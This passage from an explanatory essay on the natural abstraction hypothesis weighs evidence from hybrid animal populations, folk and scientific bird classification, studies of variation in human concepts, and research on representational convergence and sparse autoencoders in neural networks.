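A natural latent can therefore be continuous. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell count a coin's bias as a natural latent over two sets of 500 tosses, if we need it only to reasonable precision. The hybrid score is a less perfect natural latent than the species label. If we already know one half of an animal's markers, the other half narrows our estimate of the score by a factor of √2, or about half a bit. This remains true however many markers we read, although half a bit becomes a smaller share of the total. The error in the species label falls almost to zero with only ten markers.

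### Rounding the score

One response is to round the score into classes, so that each animal has a definite value. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, proved a general result about replacing an uncertain latent with a definite one. Suppose a latent approximately meets the conditions for two parts of a system, in the looser sense that each part adds little information about the latent once the other is known. Then the two parts together exactly determine some other latent, whose total error is at most a fixed multiple of the original error. This proof replaced a 2025 proof by Wentworth and Lorell that contained an invalid step. Lorell produced it with the help of AI systems, in a language that a computer can check. The multiple was initially 1,771, and other researchers soon reduced it to 96. Tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

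In the mixed population, the score's errors total about 1 bit, with none from mediation and half a bit from each half of the markers. We can instead use all 2,000 markers to sort the animals into 20 classes of equal width, from 0–0.05 to 0.95–1. These classes leave about 0.46 bits of shared information unexplained, and someone who sees only one half of the markers has about 0.45 bits of uncertainty about the class. Counting that uncertainty for each half brings the total to about 1.4 bits, so rounding adds only about 0.4 bits. Ten classes are easier to identify from one half, with only 0.22 bits of uncertainty, but they leave a full bit of shared information unexplained.

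However, nothing determines where the classes should begin, whereas the unrounded score needs no boundaries. If another biologist moved every boundary up by 0.01, the new classes would work about as well, yet roughly one animal in five would change class. Lorell's result shows that a good set of classes exists, but many almost identical sets can exist too.

### A few hybrids between two species

Most pairs of species that hybridise fall between these extremes. In the third population, 5% of the animals are hybrids, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rest are divided equally between pure A and pure B. The markers again differ completely between the parent species.

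Suppose we use three labels: A, B and hybrid. Half of an animal's markers are nearly always enough to identify its label. A pure animal's markers are all of one type, so we can predict them all from the label. The two halves of a hybrid's markers still share about 3.9 bits that the label "hybrid" does not explain, but only 5% of the animals are hybrids, so the average over all animals is 0.05 × 3.9, or about 0.2 bits. The three labels account for about 86% of the shared information. If we used only two labels and put each hybrid with the nearer parent, about 0.4 bits would remain unexplained.

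The unexplained information grows in proportion to the hybrids' share of the population, reaching 0.8 bits at 20% and 1.9 bits at 50%. The labels gradually leave out more of what a score would record, but there is no point at which they suddenly stop working.

The score mediates in all these populations. Without hybrids, it takes only the values 0 and 1, so it carries the same information as the species label. The theory therefore favours a label where there is a gap in the scores and a continuous score where there is none, and a population can change gradually from one case to the other. With 5% hybrids, a learner with limited memory might reasonably use labels for most animals and keep scores only for the hybrids.

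### Two observers with different cut-offs

Suppose two observers both use the label "closer to A", but one applies it to animals scoring above 0.5 and the other to animals scoring above 0.6. In the mixed population, they label 10% of the animals differently, those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6.

Neither observer has the better concept. The label with a cut-off of 0.6 is just as easy to recover from the other half of the markers, with an uncertainty of about 0.057 bits compared with 0.058 for the original label. It leaves only about 0.03 bits more unexplained. A cut-off of 0.51 would be even closer to the original. Separation of concepts rules out near-identical alternatives like these, but they can all be highly redundant at once, so we cannot choose between them by redundancy alone.

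The same two observers would almost never disagree about the two separate species. If they read only ten markers per animal and judged it by the share that show type A, they would disagree only about animals with exactly six type A markers, which are about 6 in 1,000. With 1,000 markers, nearly every animal would have a share close to 0.9 or 0.1, and disagreements would practically disappear. In the population with 5% hybrids, where the observers know the true scores, they disagree on 0.5% of the animals.

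*A visual guide to natural latents* gives a similar example with flowers. In a field of red tulips less than 1 metre tall and yellow sunflowers more than 1.5 metres tall, one observer might define a tulip as a red flower under 1 metre, and another as one under 1.2 metres. They classify every plant the same way because none is between 1 and 1.2 metres tall.

The two observers of the mixed population still agree on 90% of the animals, so high agreement alone would not show that they had learned the same concept.

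### Real hybrids and the choice of markers

Real animals have two copies of each marker, and the hybrid score does not record how those copies are paired. In *Estimating ancestry and heterozygosity of hybrids using molecular markers*, Fitzpatrick (2012) points out that a first-generation hybrid and the offspring of two such hybrids both have an expected score of 0.5. But the first-generation hybrid has one copy from each parent population at every marker, while the offspring has such a pair at only about half of them. If the two halves of our data included both copies, they would also share information about the pairing, so the score alone would no longer mediate and we would need a second number to describe the pairing.

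Fitzpatrick compared this two-number description with labels in a real population. People brought barred tiger salamanders from Texas to California in the 1940s and 1950s, and the introduced salamanders had been interbreeding with the native species for roughly 20 to 30 generations. Fitzpatrick used 65 markers from 255 larvae and six standard labels: two for pure animals, one each for first- and second-generation hybrids, and two for crosses between a first-generation hybrid and a pure parent. The two continuous numbers fitted significantly better than any label for 233 of the larvae. Most of the other 22 looked like second-generation hybrids, but they almost certainly were not, given the history of the ponds.

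When Fitzpatrick allowed only the six labels, extra markers made the classifications more confident, until every larva had a single clear label. A classifier restricted to a fixed list can therefore assign labels with high confidence even when the animals form a continuum.

Too few markers cause a different problem, because later-generation hybrids can look like first-generation ones by chance. An earlier study of *Ensatina* salamanders, at a site where the ends of their ring meet, used three nuclear markers and identified 22 of 46 hybrids as first-generation. But a second-generation hybrid has a one-in-eight chance of carrying a mixed pair at all three markers, as a first-generation hybrid would. If all 46 had been second-generation hybrids, about six would have looked first-generation. Fitzpatrick's stricter method still supported 17 of the 22, but he advised treating even these with suspicion.

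The even spread of scores in the invented mixed population is also hard to maintain. Fitzpatrick simulated a randomly mating population of 100 animals, founded by equal numbers from two parent populations. For two generations the animals formed clear clusters that matched the standard labels. The clusters then blurred into a continuum, but by about the tenth generation nearly all the animals had scores close to 0.5. The scores stayed widely spread only when many pure animals kept arriving. If every animal has a score of 0.5, the score doesn't distinguish one animal from another, and a single label for the whole population is enough.

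The calculation also treats markers as independent, but animals inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. If two neighbouring markers fall into different halves, one helps to predict the other even when we know the score. Putting each chromosome entirely in one half would avoid most of this problem.

The choice of markers matters more. Biologists usually look for markers that differ strongly between the parent populations, so they first have to decide which animals are pure. *Porous barriers?*, a study of long-eared bats, counted animals as pure only if their estimated ancestry was above 0.96, while *Population genetic structure and hybrid zone analyses for species delimitation*, on Japanese toads, required more than 0.98.

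They must also decide how strongly a marker has to differ. *triangulaR*, which describes software for analysing hybrids, reports a simulation of two populations that had diverged only slightly. Just 15 markers differed completely between them. Accepting markers whose frequencies differed by at least 0.75 raised the number to 89 and gave more precise results for second-generation hybrids and crosses back to a parent.

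For European crows, the choice of genome positions could change which summary is better under the theory. A learner who used only the 82 positions that separated every carrion crow from every hooded crow in the sample would find two clear groups, much like the invented species A and B. If the learner instead chose positions at random from the rest of the genome, they might find little reason to use either the species label or a score based on plumage ancestry.

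## Whether different people draw the same boundaries

People who name animals without studying their DNA must also choose markers, usually traits they can see or hear, such as plumage, size and song. If hunters in New Guinea and museum ornithologists sort birds into the same groups, it may be because the birds really fall into those groups, or because the hunters and ornithologists have the same kind of eyes, ears and brains.

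### Names for birds

Ernst Mayr made the best-known comparison while collecting birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea. He lent guns to local hunters and wrote down their name for each kind of bird. In an account recorded by the Academy of Achievement, he recalled collecting 137 species, for which the hunters had 136 names. They used one name for two small green warblers, and every other name matched a single species.

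In 1966 Jared Diamond reported an almost equally close match between scientific species and the bird names of the Fore, another New Guinea people. According to Ludwig's *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*, such results persuaded many anthropologists that people everywhere recognise the same gaps in nature. One of them, Brent Berlin, demonstrated this by tipping a basket of brightly coloured Amazonian bird skins onto a classroom table. He reported that an untrained student would always sort them into the same piles as ornithologists and the Huambisa and Aguaruna people who had supplied the birds.

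A more systematic comparison found good but less perfect agreement. Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, used lists of bird names that anthropologists had compiled with speakers of three unrelated languages, and studied everyday names at about the level of "duck" or "pigeon". A name counted as a perfect match if it covered all the local members of one scientific group (a species, genus or family) and nothing else. Using a scientific checklist from 1974, they found perfect matches for 55 of 77 names in Anindilyakwa (from an island off northern Australia), 76 of 86 in Tlingit (Alaska) and 51 of 68 in Zapotec (Mexico).

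One of the mismatches is the Anindilyakwa name *yukwurrijija*, which covers the little eagle, the black falcon and two kites, but not the brown falcon. Scientists put the two falcons in one genus, so the Anindilyakwa group and the genus overlap, but neither contains the other.

### Why plants and insects match less well

Berlin and his colleagues also compared 471 everyday plant names used by Tzeltal Maya people in southern Mexico with botanical species. According to LON-CAPA's *Lecture 12. Ethnobiological classification*, a teaching page on Berlin's work, 291 of the names (62%) matched exactly one species, 163 covered two or more species, and 17 covered only part of a species. Of those 163, 65 covered species from more than one genus, such as *tah*, which covers several pines and at least one fir.

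A name that covers several whole species is still consistent with the boundaries between them, so most of the disagreement between Tzeltal speakers and botanists is about how finely to divide plants. Ornithologists with rival species lists often disagree about how finely to divide birds.

Birds probably match better because most are active by day and recognise each other partly by colour and song, which people can also perceive. Many plant species hybridise, which blurs the differences between them. Insects may be difficult mainly because there are so many species. Berlin found that a language rarely has more than about 500 everyday names for animals, and the same is true for plants. A tropical forest can contain thousands of insect species, so most of them share a name or have none.

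Usefulness also affects where people draw boundaries. Berlin thought people mostly name the most distinctive species around them, but he accepted that they divide crops and other valuable plants more finely for practical reasons. This may help explain why the Hanunóo people of the Philippines, whom Harold Conklin studied in the 1950s, recognised more than 1,800 kinds of plant where botanists counted fewer than 1,300 species.

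### Objections to the evidence from names

The best-known figures may overstate how closely folk categories match scientific ones. When Berlin and his colleagues first analysed Tzeltal plant names in 1966, they found that only 34% corresponded to a botanical species, and they explained the names mainly by the plants' cultural uses. The later figure of 62% covers only everyday names, which may explain part of the difference. Ludwig adds that researchers looking for agreement tended to treat categories with no scientific counterpart as minor exceptions.

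Another objection is that people agree because they have similar minds. The anthropologist Scott Atran pointed out that many cultures have categories such as "tree" and "bug", which match no group in scientific classification. He also suggested that older scientific classifications match everyday names because scientists relied on the same common sense as everyone else.

Wilson and Kemp tested this idea by examining which pairs of birds share a name. They measured how far apart two birds are in three ways: by their positions in the 1974 checklist, which relied mostly on visible form and behaviour, in a 2023 checklist influenced by DNA, and on an evolutionary tree. The 1974 checklist predicted shared names best in all three languages. Adding 11 body measurements, such as weight and beak length, improved the predictions further. For instance, the little eagle and the whistling kite belong to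 different families in the 1974 checklist but have similar bodies. They share a name in Anindilyakwa, and adding the measurements raised the predicted chance of this from 39% to 66%.

Wilson and Kemp conclude that human perception explains part of the agreement. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the DNA-influenced checklist still matched 55, 74 and 52 of the names in the three languages, almost the same as before. Atran's example of "tree" is less damaging to the natural abstraction hypothesis than to Berlin's view of species, because a category can help people predict where to find shade and timber even if trees are not a single evolutionary branch.

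A third problem is that each comparison took place in one locality, where intermediates between bird species are rare. Mallet and Coyne, who disagree about much else, both expect clear groups in such places. Hunters on either side of a hybrid zone might draw the line differently, but Mayr could not have discovered this from his comparison.

Gaps can also hide differences between people's concepts, as in the field of tulips and sunflowers. The match between names is therefore good evidence that people notice the same gaps, but weak evidence that their concepts are identical.

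People may lack a word for a group even when a clear gap separates it from other groups. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) describes birds as an unusually distinct class, with several features that all birds share. Yet Anindilyakwa has no word that means just "bird". Its nearest equivalent, *wurrajija*, also covers bats and most insects.

### How many concepts of a finch there are

People may use the same name for something but have different concepts of it. Researchers can look for these differences by asking people what they think the named things are like. Marti, Wu and colleagues did this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a 2023 study from Celeste Kidd's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. They used ten animals, including the finch, penguin and whale, and ten American politicians.

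In the first experiment, each of 1,799 people received one of these words and answered 36 questions about it, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. The researchers asked every question twice. People gave the same answer both times 88% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

For each word, a computer program then sorted people with similar answers into clusters. It added a cluster only if the better fit to the answers justified the extra complexity. It also allowed for people's inconsistency, so that a few changed answers would not count as a new concept. The program found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

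Some variants of a concept might be too rare to appear in the sample. To estimate how many they had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If a survey finds *S* species, of which *f*₁ appear only once and *f*₂ appear exactly twice, the basic estimate of the total is approximately

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose the program finds ten clusters, four with one person each and two with two people each. The formula adds 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen clusters, for a total of 14. Using a refined version of this formula, the researchers concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. They estimated that the chance of two randomly chosen people sharing a variant is 14% to 70% for animals, depending on the animal, and 13% to 33% for politicians.

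People were largely unaware of these differences. For each answer, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. Their guesses averaged about two-thirds at most levels of actual agreement, and most people thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them.

In the second experiment, on features, sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions based on those adjectives, such as "Is a finch smart?" Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The program found 6 to 11 clusters for each animal, close to the result of the first experiment.

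### What the variants mean for Wentworth's claim

Wentworth holds that two people do not have close but different notions of the same thing. At face value, the Berkeley results contradict this, since people who all use the word "finch" without difficulty seem to have several different notions of a finch. The results also weaken any argument that relies on people's impression that they understand each other, including the argument that people learn a word from a few examples and end up with the same meaning.

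But the experiments may have measured people's associations with a word rather than their concept of the thing. In the first experiment, 6 of the 36 questions about finches compared two animals that are not birds, such as a salmon and a seal. One person might choose the seal because it breathes air, and another might choose the salmon because it is smaller. Their answers would differ even if they had the same idea of a finch.

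The results for politicians make this problem clearer. "Abraham Lincoln" refers to one man, and two people can agree completely about who he was while disagreeing about which other presidents he resembled. Yet the program found more variants for politicians than for animals, so it must be detecting differences in what people believe or emphasise, whether or not they also disagree about what the word refers to. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements depend on which aspects people compare, and that people may interpret an adjective such as "interesting" differently.

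The clusters also do not establish that the variants are distinct. Suppose people differ only in how much weight they give to an animal's habitat rather than its body, and these weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each of the 36 questions has a weight at which people switch from one answer to the other. If these switching points are also evenly spread, two people whose weights differ by 0.1 will disagree on three or four questions because of that difference, about as many as one person answers differently when asked again. A clustering program could therefore group people with similar weights and separate those whose weights differ more, dividing an even spread into several clusters. Fitzpatrick's salamanders showed a similar effect when a method that allowed only six labels gave confident classifications of animals that formed a continuum.

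Marti and colleagues also plotted people on a map that placed those with similar answers close together, and each cluster mostly occupied its own area. But neighbouring sections of a continuum would also occupy their own areas. The main text of their paper does not compare the clusters with a model in which people vary continuously. Continuous variation would be worse for Wentworth's claim than a few well-separated variants, because each person's concept would be almost the same as some other people's.

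### Distances between definitions

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured how much people's meanings differ without first sorting them into clusters. They asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts by completing a sentence such as "A plant is…" in 100 to 150 characters. A language model called a sentence encoder then converted each definition into a list of 768 numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings get similar lists.

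For each concept, the researchers compared each person's definition with every other person's. They called the average similarity "sharedness". A sharedness of 1 means that all the definitions have the same position in the encoder's space.

| Type of concept | General | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Plant 0.787 | Flower 0.814 | Rose 0.846 |
| Manufactured | Clothing 0.809 | Jacket 0.847 | Blazer 0.833 |
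| Social | Game 0.789 | Board game 0.815 | Chess 0.822 |

People agreed most about jackets and roses and least about plants. In each row, the most general concept had the lowest score, as one might expect when a word covers very different things. Natural kinds scored about the same as other concepts, although the researchers had expected that contact with the same plants might make people's ideas of them more alike. "Rose" scored almost the same as "jacket", and "plant" scored slightly below "game".

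The study tested only three concepts of each type, so it is weak evidence against a special role for natural kinds. Most of the participants were young, and about 81% were not native English speakers. Two people could also have the same idea of a rose but mention different things, such as thorns or Valentine's Day.

The study allows a rough test of the weaker form of Wentworth's claim, that people's versions of one concept differ far less from each other than from neighbouring concepts. Two definitions of "rose" were on average 0.15 apart, on a scale where 0 means they are in the same position. A definition of "rose" was 0.20 from one of "flower" and 0.34 from one of "jacket". Versions of "rose" were therefore only a little closer to each other than to "flower". However, part of the 0.15 must come from differences in wording, and "flower" is an especially demanding comparison because every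 rose is a flower, so "tulip" would have been a better test.

Durstewitz and Buehler also found that some people's definitions were consistently further from everyone else's, and that this accounted for between 65% and 73% of the variation in distance. They take this as evidence that people have stable personal versions of concepts. But each person defined each concept only once, so an unusual definition could reflect a lasting difference in meaning or just an odd choice of words that day.

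Another part of the study suggests that the personal differences are small in practice. People chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for "plant". The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from somebody else's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so most of the improvement over guessing came from what people's definitions had in common.

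### Agreeing on examples and agreeing on features

Someone who believes that snakes are slimy may still recognise every snake correctly. Hampton uses this example to distinguish agreement about which things a word covers from agreement about what those things are like. Views differ on whether this person has the wrong concept of a snake or the right concept and a false belief about snakes.

The second view fits Putnam's account of words like "gold", in which people with different theories can refer to the same substance. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, contrast this with Peter Gärdenfors's theory that a word refers to a region of a mental space in which similar things lie close together. If two people's regions differ slightly, so do their concepts, though Gärdenfors thinks communication and dealing with the same world bring the regions closer together.

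Wentworth's example of trees favours Putnam's view, since learning that wood consists of cells did not give people a new concept of a tree. On that view, much of the Berkeley evidence does not count against Wentworth's claim. But if supporters of the claim explain every difference as a difference in knowledge, no result could count against it. They also regard a concept as a summary that helps people make predictions, and people who expect different things of snakes will sometimes make different predictions.

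Asking people to classify examples gives a more direct test. In studies that Hampton reviews, people agree about typical members of categories such as "fruit" and "weapon" but disagree about borderline ones. They also tend to change their minds about the borderline cases when asked again later. People are generally more consistent with themselves than with each other, so some of the disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between them.

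Everyday categories don't always nest neatly either. Most people accept that a child's car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but they typically deny that a car seat is furniture. If so, "chair" and "furniture" overlap without either containing the other. Hampton suggests this happens because people judge membership by similarity. Even if A is similar to B and B to C, A may not be similar to C, and the same is true of the ability to interbreed.

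People may treat intermediate cases differently for natural kinds than for manufactured things, even if their definitions of natural kinds are no more alike. In one experiment that Hampton describes, researchers gradually changed the features of an imaginary building from those of a church to those of an art gallery. People became steadily less likely to call it a church and correspondingly more likely to call it an art gallery. But when the researchers mixed the features of two animals, people were reluctant to put the result in either category. They seemed to see a gap between the two kinds of animal that they did not see between the two kinds of building.

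### An experiment to separate variants from a continuum

Researchers could use the method that the worked comparison applied to species labels to test whether people's concepts form distinct variants. They would ask several hundred people many questions about one concept, repeat the questions some weeks later to measure how consistently each person answers, and randomly split the questions in half. Using the first half, they would assign each person to a variant and also record that person's exact answers.

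If the variants are distinct, knowing someone's variant should be enough to predict their answers to the second half, apart from random inconsistency. If people vary continuously, accounting for small differences between people with the same variant would improve the predictions.

Adding more questions would further test whether people fall into discrete variants or vary continuously. With eight equally common variants, the two halves could share at most 3 bits of information about a person, since log₂ 8 = 3. If people varied continuously in one respect, the shared information would keep growing by about half a bit each time the number of questions doubled, as it did for hybrid scores. The 36 questions in the Berkeley study are probably too few to show the difference.

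The questions should include examples as well as features. In 1973 the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagree most about unusual shapes. A modern version could show each person hundreds of containers and estimate where their line falls. If the lines bunched at a few positions, people would have a few distinct concepts of a cup. If the lines were spread evenly, many people would have close but different concepts, which would contradict Wentworth's account.

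The same method would work with animals if researchers used pictures of real hybrids, such as crows with intermediate plumage. They could then compare people who live in the hybrid zone with people who have seen only black crows or only grey ones. If all three groups put the boundary in the same place, their agreement could not be due simply to a lack of intermediates where they learned the names.

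## Whether AI systems learn distinct or graded concepts

Crow-watchers might agree because they have similar brains, but AI systems can differ more than people do. If a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text end up with similar concepts, similar brains cannot be the reason, although both networks learned from material that people produced.

AI systems could come to represent the world in similar ways without sharing a set of separate concepts. For example, two networks could arrange every cat in Scotland in the same order, from most domestic to most wild, without either having a concept of a wildcat.

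### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Most research has addressed whether different networks learn similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

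Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few well. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions when complicated ones would fit the data equally well.

To measure agreement, the researchers compared which items each network treats as similar. A network represents a photograph or caption as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. Suppose one photograph shows a finch. We find the ten photographs nearest to it in a vision model's space, and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's space. If three of those captions belong to photographs among the ten, the finch scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all the photographs.

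Among 78 vision models, those that did better on standard visual tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the highest score between the two types was only 0.16. This is far above the 0.01 or so that two unrelated networks would score by chance with 1,024 pictures, but it means the models shared, on average, fewer than two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Longer captions raised the score, so part of the gap probably arises because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

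### How well the evidence for convergence has held up

The score depends heavily on how many pictures the researchers use. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison with up to a million captioned images, and the overlap between neighbours falls to about 1%. That is still about a thousand times the overlap expected by chance with ten neighbours, but the paper calls it "partial coarse agreement, not convergence". The tendency for better language models to agree more with vision models also weakens as the collection grows.

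A plausible explanation is that a small collection tests only broad categories. If it contains eleven birds, the finch's ten nearest neighbours will be the other ten birds in any model that groups birds together. A million pictures may include thousands of finches, and two models then match only if the same ten pictures are closest in both. The results would make sense if models shared a category such as "bird" but arranged its members differently.

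Some measures of similarity also rise just because networks get bigger. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each offer 100 pairs, while two with 50 layers each offer 2,500, so the best match is likely to be higher even if the networks are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for such effects by measuring how far the real score exceeded scores from many random shuffles of the data, in which items no longer matched. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the networks' spaces disappeared. Models trained on different kinds of data still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

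*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that, unlike the others, the measures that survived the correction cover small neighbourhoods rather than the whole space and compare the identity of neighbours rather than distances. It concludes that networks converge on structure rather than geometry. But Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument implies that the distances should match too, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes.

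Agreement between networks also depends on the inputs researchers give them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement fully, because a representation depends on both the model and its input. Uneven sampling raised a similar problem in the dispute over bacterial species.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that different models share a structure of meanings but rejects the Platonic explanation for it. It argues that representations cannot converge on events in the world because those events are not representations.

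### Why matching spaces can hide different concepts

Even if future networks scored a perfect 1 and also agreed about every distance, they might still use different concepts. One network might record the speed and temperature of gears on separate axes, putting one gear at (3, 1) and another at (1, 3), about 2.83 apart. A second network might record two blends instead, (speed + temperature)/√2 and (speed − temperature)/√2. It would put the same gears at about (2.83, 1.41) and (2.83, −1.41), which are also 2.83 apart. The distances match because the second network's space is a rotation of the first, and rotation leaves every distance unchanged.

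No measure based on distances or neighbours can tell these networks apart, although one uses speed and temperature and the other uses blends of them. The theorem about natural latents has the same limitation.

Joining parts of two networks does not settle the matter either. Huh and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers fed the output of one vision network's early layers into the later layers of another. The combined network worked well once the researchers trained a simple layer to connect the two parts. But a connecting layer can turn blends back into speed and temperature, so this success shows only that the information is there and easy to convert. The early layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges, were also more interchangeable than the later ones, where we would expect to find concepts such as "finch".

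*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as the claim that all observations come from one hidden space. Extracting individual concepts requires a further assumption, called sparsity, that each observation involves only a few of the many things the space can describe. A photograph of a finch, for example, involves feathers and a beak but not gears, traffic or handwriting. Sparsity is the reason some axes of the space are better than others.

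A pattern in a network might respond to every wildcat the network has been shown and also to a few striped domestic cats. It could represent wildcats, with the responses to domestic cats being errors, or it could represent striped cats in general, with no errors. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding between these interpretations the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on statistical association, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot solve it, and suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

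Individual units provide better evidence for shared concepts. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found "Rosetta neurons", single units in different vision models that respond to the same visual patterns. A unit has a definite axis, so a match between units is harder to explain by rotation. However, finding some matching units does not show that most of a network's concepts have a match.

### Whether a network has one list of features

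Most units in a network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in combinations of units. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first. It approximates a layer's activity *x*, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, as a sum:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *aₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a fixed direction in the network's space, and each *a* is that direction's strength for a particular input. There may be tens of thousands of directions, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Researchers then examine which inputs activate a direction, and if only text about cats does, they call it a cat feature.

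If a network's concepts form a discrete set, sparse autoencoders that work well should all find the same list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a list exists. The list had to be unique and complete, and its features had to be atomic, meaning they do not divide into simpler ones.

Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find a complete set of features by moving features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. They then tested whether the features were atomic by training another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Many features from a large autoencoder were combinations of features from a smaller one. A "wildcat" feature, for instance, might combine "cat", "wild animal"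 and "Scotland". They suggest that researchers either look for better methods or choose the size of autoencoder that suits their task.

A broad feature can also split into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Splitting alone threatens discreteness no more than it does when ornithologists divide one bird species into three. The harder problem is that autoencoders of the same size can learn different features in different training runs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

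A continuum in the network could cause both effects. Suppose a network stores the hybrid scores of cats along a curve. A single feature of varying strength can only describe positions along a straight line, so the autoencoder will cover the curve with several features, each active over one stretch. A larger autoencoder can use shorter stretches. Nothing determines exactly where each stretch should begin, so another run may divide the curve at different points.

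But the instability may come from the tool. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that a single feature can combine several meanings and that different features can duplicate one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines. A poor tool could give unstable lists even for a network with perfectly separate concepts, just as a poor clustering program can divide two clear groups of animals in the wrong place.

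Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by building some artificial networks with separate concepts and others with continuous ones, then running the same autoencoder several times on each. The variation seen in real networks would be good evidence of a continuum if the autoencoder's features varied between runs only for the continuous networks, but weak evidence if they varied for both kinds.

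### Colour as a shared continuum

Colour is a clear case in which different systems learn similar structure without needing separate concepts. Huh and colleagues explain how this could happen by measuring how often two colours occur together. The pointwise mutual information of colours *a* and *b* is

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Suppose orange, yellow and blue each make up 5% of the pixels in a set of photographs. If colours were scattered at random, 0.25% of neighbouring pairs would have orange first and yellow second. If the real figure is 1%, orange and yellow occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If orange comes first and blue second in 0.125% of pairs, half as often as they would by chance, their PMI is −1 bit.

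Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised world, certain learners will represent things so that the similarity between any two equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from a constant. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Such a learner would put orange near yellow and far from blue. When the researchers arranged colours by how often they occurred together in a set of small photographs, the layout roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. Language models trained only on text produced a similar layout.

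A method that uses pictures, models that use words, and human vision converge on the layout of colours. But there is always another colour between an orange and a yellow. Two systems could have the same layout and still divide orange from yellow in slightly different places, and the layout would give no reason to prefer either division. The experiments tested a limited set of colours, so they recovered an arrangement of points rather than an unbroken surface. Even so, agreement about colour does not support the claim that shared concepts must be discrete.

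Wyss (2025) argues in *How to Tame Your LLM* that the continuous activity of language models is discrete underneath. Wyss describes a model's internal state as moving, while the model processes words, through a continuous space that divides into finitely many basins of stable meaning. The proof is weak evidence for this, because it assumes that the movement consists of a discrete series of patterns. It keeps only the patterns above a threshold and puts each state in the basin of whichever pattern is strongest there. A different threshold could give a different number of basins. Assigning states by their strongest pattern would also draw boundaries through an even continuum, as the label "closer to parent A" does in a population with every degree of mixture.

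### Clusters that come from labels

Training can create clusters inside a network, so finding them there does not show that they exist in the world. Many vision models are trained on photographs with fixed labels. For each photograph, the network gives every label a probability, and the training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 still reduces the penalty, so training keeps moving the network's representations of photographs with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart. The penalty does not reward preserving differences within a label. In the extreme case, which researchers call neural collapse, all the photographs with one label have nearly the same representation.

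Suppose we trained a network on photographs of cats with hybrid scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and labelled those above 0.5 "wildcat". If the network could estimate the scores from the photographs, training would push its representations of cats at 0.49 and 0.51 apart and pull those of cats at 0.51 and 0.99 together. The representations would then form two tight clusters, even though there was no gap in the cats' scores.

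Huh and colleagues found a possible sign of this effect. CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures to their captions, agreed less with language models after further training to sort photographs into fixed categories. The further training may have removed some of the information that pictures and text share.

Clusters also appear in networks that learned without labels. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, used DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images. Vera kept the model unchanged and taught simple learning programs to attach invented words, such as "slithy", to its representations of small photographs. Some words referred to one ordinary category, such as frogs, and others to two categories that were similar, moderately different, or far apart.

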